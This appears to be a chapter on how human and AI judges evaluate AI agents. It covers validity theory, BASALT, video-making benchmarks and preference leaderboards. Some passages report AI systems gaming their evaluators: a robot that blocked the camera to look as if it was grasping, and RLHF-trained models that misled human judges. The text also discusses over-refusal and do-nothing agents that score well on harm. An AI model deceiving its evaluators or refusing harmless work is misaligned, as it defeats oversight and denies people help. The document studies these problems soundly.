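P wins if success means only achieving the goal, but Q wins if it also means doing no harm. An organiser with the separate answers can calculate both figures. Nobody can tell from the combined mark alone whether P is less capable or more careless. DeepMind's strict success marks had the same drawback.

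The annotators for *CUARewardBench* also marked individual actions that were important to the outcome, including bad actions in successful attempts and good actions in failed ones. These marks can give an agent's builders useful information that the overall result doesn't. For *AgentRewardBench*, the experts discussed their disagreements until they settled on a clear answer. This probably improved the final marks, but they don't show how often the experts disagreed at first.

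### What customers say about a service agent

An agent's users can also judge it. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop. In one task, the customer wanted a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Three separate groups each went through all 165 tasks with the same AI agent, producing 495 conversations.

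After each conversation, the customer said whether the agent had completed the task and rated six qualities of the interaction: efficiency, the number of questions, the effort of answering them, human-likeness, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again. They also gave an overall score from 1 to 5.

The question about success had five answers. Four ranged from failure through partial progress and completion to exceeding expectations. The fifth was for an agent that could not do the task because of company policy and clearly explained this. Such a refusal can be what the company wants, even though the customer doesn't get the refund or booking. A yes-or-no question would not distinguish it from an ordinary failure. However, "exceeded expectations" adds quality to a question that is otherwise about completion.

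A program also checked whether the airline's or shop's database ended up in the expected state. Its results had little relation to the customers' opinions. Customers considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. Of the conversations that passed, they called 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful, so they reported full success in at most 67%. Their quality ratings were also distributed almost identically in the two groups.

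This disagreement doesn't show whether the participants or the program was right. A customer may believe an agent that says it changed their booking when it changed the wrong one, and the program would catch that. But the program can reject a solution that a real customer would accept, and other researchers have found errors in this set of tasks and checks. The participants were also acting, so a mistake in their booking had no consequences for them.

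Zhou and colleagues mainly compare the survey answers with the program's results and with answers from AI models. These comparisons don't show how closely a person's answer about success matches the same person's ratings of efficiency or human-likeness. A close match could partly be due to a halo effect, and a second customer's ratings can't show how large that effect is because nobody else had the same conversation.

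The comparison with AI judges shows that a judge can be generous on one question and strict on another. GPT-5.1 rated human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-level scale, and willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-level one. But it rated task success slightly lower than they did. Subtracting a fixed amount from all of its scores would therefore not make them match people's.

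### Explaining without pointing

Viewers gave both kinds of judgment about the same videos in a study by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VisualTalk-Bench*. Each agent answered a question about a company's finances or a school subject with a video in which an artificial presenter talks about a chart or diagram. The 26 participants rated the videos from 1 to 5 on three criteria and also chose the explanation they preferred overall for each question. These are the average ratings and the choices:

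| Agent | Visual guidance | Pointing accuracy | Explanation | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar-O | 3.59 | 3.62 | 3.70 | 76 (42.0%) |
| Seedance-backed | 2.94 | 3.03 | 3.21 | 30 (16.6%) |
| MiniMax-backed | 2.79 | 2.93 | 3.09 | 31 (17.1%) |
| HeyGen-backed | 2.05 | 2.04 | 3.42 | 34 (18.8%) |

Avatar-O, which the researchers built, came first on every question, but the order of the other three depended on the question. The HeyGen-backed agent came last by a wide margin on guidance and pointing, but second on explanation and overall preference. An automatic analysis found that its presenter never clearly pointed at what it was talking about. Apparently many viewers could follow the narration and the chart without that help.

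Averaging the three ratings would have misrepresented what viewers preferred. The HeyGen-backed agent would have come last with an average of 2.50, well behind MiniMax at 2.94 and Seedance at 3.06. Two of the three criteria are about directing the viewer's attention, so the average counts the agent's weakness there twice.

The agent's second place is less certain than its last place. Overall preferences of 34, 31 and 30 are too close to separate the three agents, and its lead on explanation is only 0.21 points. Zhang and colleagues ran no significance tests, and 18 of the 26 participants answered only part of their questionnaire. But the agent was at least competitive on explanation and 0.74 points behind the next agent on guidance, and a few missing answers are unlikely to explain that contrast.

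### Judging finished work

People can judge an agent's document, spreadsheet or video without watching the agent make it. In GDPval, a test of work from real occupations, experts compare finished products, as Diao, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *VibeVideoBench*. The spreadsheets in *MBABench-2.0* are instead scored against a detailed rubric.

Diao and colleagues used both methods on videos that agents had made by writing code. Nine agents had an hour for each of 239 tasks, such as a classroom lesson or an explanation of a research paper. People saw the instructions and two anonymous videos side by side. They picked the video that better matched the instructions and was better overall, or chose a tie or "both bad". Three panels of AI judges scored each video from 1 to 5 on visual quality, aesthetics, timing, audio and the logic of the content.

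The average of the five scores ranked the agents almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But it seems to have understated one serious fault. The AI judges gave GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol practically the same average (3.736 and 3.735). People rated Sol 200 Elo points lower, which implies they would prefer GLM's video about 76% of the time.

A likely reason for Sol's low rating is that 48 of its 213 playable videos had no audio track. The AI judges penalised Sol mainly on audio, which makes up only a fifth of the average, but a viewer who wants a spoken lesson may reject a silent one however good it looks. AI judges scored the criteria and people gave the overall verdicts, so the low rating may also reflect faults that people noticed and the AI judges missed.

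### Which attempts count?

People compared only videos that they could play. Some agents often failed to deliver one, usually because they started the final rendering too late or chose a method that was too slow. Diao and colleagues therefore also calculated the AI judges' scores with every missing video counted as zero:

| Agent | Playable videos, of 239 | Rank by people's preferences | AI judges' rank, playable videos only | AI judges' rank, missing videos as zero |
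|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 238 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 239 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 232 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 184 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 236 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 213 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 179 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 193 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 213 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

The rank correlation with people's preferences falls from 0.98 to 0.77 when missing videos are included. The drop comes from a change in what the score measures, not from worse judging by the AI judges. The score now measures how good a video the user can expect from one attempt, whereas people judged only videos that existed. Which attempts to count is therefore part of the question, even though the wording doesn't mention it.

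Counting missing videos as zero is the same as multiplying the completion rate by the average quality, one of the rules for combining scores discussed earlier. Gemini 4 Argon averages 3.99 on the videos it delivers, but it delivers only 77% of them, so it scores 3.07. It would still come seventh if each missing video got a 1, the lowest mark a delivered video can get, instead of a zero.

Researchers who include the failures still have to choose between averaging scores and counting wins. When missing videos count as zero, Argon beats Sol on 142 tasks, loses on 82 and ties on 15, but Sol has the higher average, 3.32 against 3.07. Argon loses several points on a task when its video is missing, but in the win count that is only one loss, the same as for a video slightly worse than Sol's. Someone who needs a video by a deadline should probably pay more attention to the average, while someone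 who can try again may care more about the quality of the videos that do arrive.

Tang and colleagues handled failures differently in their comparisons of simulated scenes. If an agent's code didn't run, raters saw a failure notice instead of a recording and could prefer the other agent's work, so the failure could count against the agent. In two comparisons both agents failed and all the raters answered that they couldn't judge, so those comparisons didn't affect the ratings.

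### Better, but good enough?

A comparison produces a winner even when neither product is usable, so Diao and colleagues let people answer "both bad." The AI judges' scores did not identify these cases. They averaged 3.81 for videos in the "both bad" pairs and 3.83 for videos in pairs where people chose a winner. Both videos scored below 3.5 in only 4% of the "both bad" pairs.

Ratings calculated from human votes lose this information too. Diao and colleagues used only votes for one video or the other. Tang and colleagues included "both poor" answers, which made up 28% of the valid answers, but counted each as half a win for each side. They did the same when raters called two reconstructions equivalent, so only the separate count of "both poor" answers distinguishes two useless reconstructions from two excellent ones.

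One remedy is to include work of a known standard in the comparisons. If an agent's reports win half their comparisons against reports that a client has already accepted, they are probably acceptable too. This depends on the reference work being good enough. The reconstructions that people had helped to build were the best in their field but still failed at about 41% of tasks, so matching them would not make an agent reliable.

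A list of requirements gives a more direct answer, but passing most of the list may not be enough. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 97.3% of the individual checks on its videos. Because each video had to pass about 54 checks, it met every core requirement on only 76.3% of tasks, as far as the judges could tell. If its failures had been spread at random, only about 23% of the videos would have passed every check, so most of its errors must have been concentrated in a minority of the videos.

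A judge's strictness also affects absolute judgments more than rankings, as it did with the teachers' grades. The three AI panels found that Opus met all the core requirements on 84%, 93% and 52% of tasks, yet each ranked it first or second among the nine agents. People would differ in the same way if an organiser asked them only whether a video was good enough, so the question should say what the video is for, such as teaching a class without further editing.

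## What do these scores measure?

Judges can agree that one agent built the better house even if they are responding partly to something other than the house, such as how confidently the agent moved. Their scores would then be reliable but not fully valid. Validity is hard to check for open-ended tasks because there is no correct score to compare with the judges' scores. Psychologists have the same problem when they measure qualities such as anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to test a measure when no available standard is good enough to compare it with.

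One of their examples is a test that treats counting the dots in a drawing as a sign of a rigid personality. The test's results can be compared with a psychiatrist's ratings, but there is no reason to treat those ratings as the standard. The psychiatrist might have called a patient rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity. If several tests and the psychiatrist tend to agree, it is sensible to conclude that they all measure something in common.

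To find out what scores measure, researchers predict what the scores should and shouldn't be related to. For example, scores on an anxiety test should agree with friends' ratings of how tense someone is. If the scores were also related to social class and career plans, the test might be measuring ambition instead.

A BASALT verdict is in the same position as the psychiatrist's rating. Messick (1995) adds, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, that validity is a property of a score's interpretation, not of the test. GoUp's waterfall score of 1.21 is good evidence that the 2022 judges preferred its recordings to those of most other entries, but weaker evidence that GoUp was good at making beautiful waterfalls. The answers about location and the picture suggest that it wasn't.

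### Leaving something out and letting something in

According to Messick, a score can leave out part of the construct it is meant to measure (construct underrepresentation) or reflect something outside it (construct-irrelevant variance). Messick thinks every assessment does both to some extent.

One measure of success in the BASALT dataset ignores nearly everything in the task instructions. Milani and colleagues needed a quick way to describe their videos of human players, so they counted an attempt as successful if the player ended it on purpose instead of dying or running out of time. By this measure, people succeeded in 98% of attempts at the waterfall task, but a player who pressed Escape after ten seconds would also count as successful.

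A rubric misses whatever its author didn't foresee. An overall verdict can also miss things, because a judge who skips through a long video may not notice damage to a village. Asking judges directly about harm at least gives them a reason to look for it.

Irrelevant influences are probably a bigger problem for overall verdicts, because judges aren't told what to ignore. Votes on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous AI models, provide good evidence of what these influences may be. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes. After accounting for which models wrote the answers, and for length, vocabulary and other features, it found that an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning. Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of 116 models by at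 least ten places in the ranking. *compar:IA* (2026) warns that some visitors may not read both answers before voting.

Irrelevant influences can also affect answers to narrow questions, for example through a halo effect. Whether an influence is irrelevant depends on how the organisers define the construct. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American teaching standards include it in a broader construct called mathematical power. BASALT's organisers have to make a similar choice about whether to count speed in the waterfall task.

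Many test designers never settle what their scores measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues, who found that more than half of the AI benchmarks they examined either had a contested definition of the concept being tested or didn't define it.

### Two qualities, two methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a validity check that doesn't require correct answers. Researchers measure at least two qualities by at least two methods, which should be as different as possible, and see which scores correlate. Agreement between two judges who fill in the same BASALT form is evidence of reliability but little evidence of validity, because the form or the video could mislead both judges in the same way.

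Suppose organisers want to measure how efficiently players move and how good their pictures are. The first method is the BASALT form, where judges watch whole episodes and answer both questions. In the second, one panel watches only a clip of the walk and marks its efficiency from 1 to 5, while another panel sees only the final picture and marks that. Here are some invented correlations between the four sets of scores:

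| | Efficiency (form) | Picture (form) | Efficiency (clips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Picture (form)** | 0.70 | | |
| **Efficiency (clips)** | 0.45 | 0.25 | |
| **Picture (clips)** | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Scores for the same quality correlate moderately across methods (0.45 for efficiency and 0.60 for the picture). Scores for different qualities correlate less across methods (0.25 and 0.30), so the scores contain some information specific to each quality.

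But Campbell and Fiske also want answers about one quality to correlate more strongly across methods than answers about different qualities do within one method. The form fails this test. Its answers about efficiency correlate more strongly with its answers about the picture (0.70) than with the other panel's marks for efficiency (0.45). When separate panels judge the walk and the picture, the two qualities correlate at only 0.20. If both methods are about equally reliable, much of the 0.70 probably comes from the form, for example through a halo effect.

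The table can't prove that the clips are the better method. Perhaps a walk is efficient only if it leads to a good spot, and the panel can't see from the clip whether it does. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two measures disagree, either measure could be wrong, and so could the idea of the construct.

Real measures often fail the same test. Campbell and Fiske reprint results from a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another and also took a word-association test. Ratings of honesty correlated 0.74 with ratings of courtesy, but only 0.12 with the word test's measure of honesty. This is partly because the word test was unreliable, but with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.38, two measures of the same quality could still have correlated at about 0.55.

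In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to 56 AI benchmarks and 53 models. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing dangerous requests, a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings better than a shared concept did. They also found that a popular test of social bias ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. In one question from that test, models read that Maria and John often go to the gym together and have to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

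Sometimes the judgments on a single form differ enough to show that they don't all come from one general impression. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They found the AI answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred them in 60.4%. One question may still have influenced the other.

### The agent that does nothing

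Another check is to compare groups that ought to differ. Cronbach and Meehl mention a scale of attitudes towards the church, whose designers checked that churchgoers and other people got different scores. The scale would be hard to trust if the scores were the same, even though going to church is not the same as having a favourable attitude towards it.

Milani and colleagues recommend the same kind of check with BASALT's random agent, which should score poorly on everything except harm to the village. But invalid answers can easily pass this check. A judge who always chose the player with the smoother camera movement would probably rank the experts above the random agent on every comparative question, even those about appearance.

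The harm question is a more demanding test because the random agent should do well on it. If judges' low opinion of this agent influenced all their answers, they might also say it damaged the village. They didn't in 2022, so a general impression can't explain all the answers.

The random agent presumably does little harm because it rarely manages to do anything. An agent that stands still can't break a wall or attack a villager, so it gets a perfect score on harm without having any ability to avoid it.

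Judging harm across all episodes can make a careless agent look safer than a careful one if the careless agent attempts the task less often. Suppose agent R tries to build a house in 20% of its episodes and damages the village in half of those attempts. Agent S tries in 90% of its episodes and damages the village in a fifth of those attempts. If neither agent does any harm in its other episodes, R harms the village in 10% of all episodes and S in 18%. R looks safer on the harm question alone, but it is two and a half times as likely as S to do damage when it tries to build.

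Organisers should therefore be wary of ranking agents on a safety criterion alone, and even warier of training agents on one, because the easiest way to get a perfect score is to do nothing. They can report how often each agent completes the task without doing harm, and include an agent that does nothing as a baseline. It also helps to count harm only in episodes where the agent tried to build, although an agent could improve that figure by attempting only the easiest villages.

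A language model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test of refusing dangerous ones. Researchers therefore introduced tests of over-refusal, which check whether a model refuses harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found that models that scored better on refusal tended to score worse on over-refusal. Someone who saw only the refusal scores could mistake excessive caution for good judgment about danger.

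### What a video can't show

A judge watching a recording sees how things look from one viewpoint, which may differ from what happened. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents using people's choices between pairs of short video clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Judges couldn't tell how far the hand was from the object, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

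More judges would not have helped, because they would all have watched the same misleading video. BASALT's question about whether animals could escape from a pen has a similar weakness. If a fence post is missing on the far side and the player never looks there, the pen seems closed. Organisers could have a program find the gap in the game's data, or add a second camera, and leave people to judge whether the pen is in a good location. The house instructions partly address this problem by asking for a tour of all the walls and the roof.

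Training on people's approval can make such errors more common, because it rewards whatever convinces the judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this with questions and programming problems that had known answers. After training, people approved of the model's answers more often, but the answers were not necessarily more correct. On one set of questions, people's error rate in judging the answers rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than random guessing. For programs, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The researchers could detect this only because they knew the right answers, and a task like building a village house has no answer key, so the same rise in approval would look like progress there.

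More recent evidence also suggests that seeming reliable is different from being right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people rated AI advisers as more persuasive, likeable and reliable than human ones. But the persuasive advantage of arguing for the truth was clearest among the human advisers.

Expert judges may be harder to mislead. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians chose between two AI answers to a medical question and scored both on several criteria. They scored the preferred answer higher for harmlessness in 54% of about 5,200 comparisons, the same in 42% and lower in only 4%. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. But in many of the 42%, both answers may have been equally safe, and it would be reasonable to prefer the clearer one.

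They also found that length, clarity and completeness together predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. They call the first three surface features, which seems wrong for completeness, since an answer that leaves out a warning can be dangerous. The same clinicians gave the scores and the preferences, so a halo effect could have raised both figures. The better argument for asking about safety separately is that clinicians can prefer one of two harmful answers, and the preference alone doesn't show that either was harmful.

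### Is preference the target or the evidence?

How serious these problems are depends partly on what the organisers want to measure. Some researchers want to measure people's preferences themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind OpenAI's post, describes the agent's goal as producing behaviour that the human prefers. The standard versions of its robot tasks penalise large forces in the joints. Judges can't see these forces, so the researchers removed the penalty as a poor representation of human preferences. An engineer might want to keep it, because large forces can wear out the joints.

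This view is convincing for looks. If nearly everyone who walks around a house finds it beautiful, it is hard to see what it would mean for them all to be wrong. Organisers who take this view should choose judges who represent the people whose preferences matter, such as ordinary players of the game. They should ask the overall question and use criteria only to explain the answers, since training the judges or giving them a rubric could replace their taste with the organisers'. The verdicts can still contain careless mistakes. Organisers must also decide how much judges should see before judging, because someone who likes the front of a house may change their mind after seeing the back.

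If the judges' overall answer is right by definition, the score shows only which recordings these judges preferred. Researchers need further evidence to predict whether people would find the agent useful in another village or in a real conversation.

On the other view, preference is fallible evidence of something else, such as whether the agent did the task or would be useful. Messick takes this position on scores in general and warns against equating a score with the construct it is meant to measure. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* calls live human judgment a "gold standard" but also reports that scores vary between people and between one person's sessions. The paper uses agreement with live judgments to support its test based on recordings. This agreement shows that the two methods rank agents similarly, but it can't reveal errors they share.

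Organisers who take the second view should choose judges for their accuracy, which may mean choosing experts, and test them on episodes with known answers. They should give judges any information about the world that the video doesn't show, and ask narrow questions that the judges can answer. They should also be willing to trust another measure over the judges if it proves better. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which first seemed to measure temperature because it roughly agreed with people's sense of hot and cold. It eventually became the standard because it was more consistent than people's sense and fitted physical theory better. A program that checks fences could replace judges' opinions about pens in the same way.

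The two views also lead to different rankings. By default, compar:IA adjusts its public ranking for length and formatting. This may remove a bias if preference is treated as evidence of ability, but it may remove something users really like if preference is itself the target. Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether the adjustment makes the ranking a better measure of ability by comparing the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For the 38 models they could match, the unadjusted ranking correlated with the index at 0.72. Adjusting for formatting lowered this to 0.70, a difference that could easily be chance, and adjusting for language and length as well lowered it to 0.64. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that the adjustment improves the ranking as a measure of ability.

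Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. To find out whether bold text misleads or helps voters, researchers would need an experiment that changes the formatting but not the content.

Organisers can decide separately what each question measures, and it helps to ask whether all the judges could be wrong. They could all miss a gap in a pen and think it is closed, so their answers are evidence of a fact that someone can check. It is much harder to see how they could all be wrong to find a house beautiful after looking at every side of it. The question of whether the house suits its village falls between these two, because judges may like the house without looking closely at the buildings around it.
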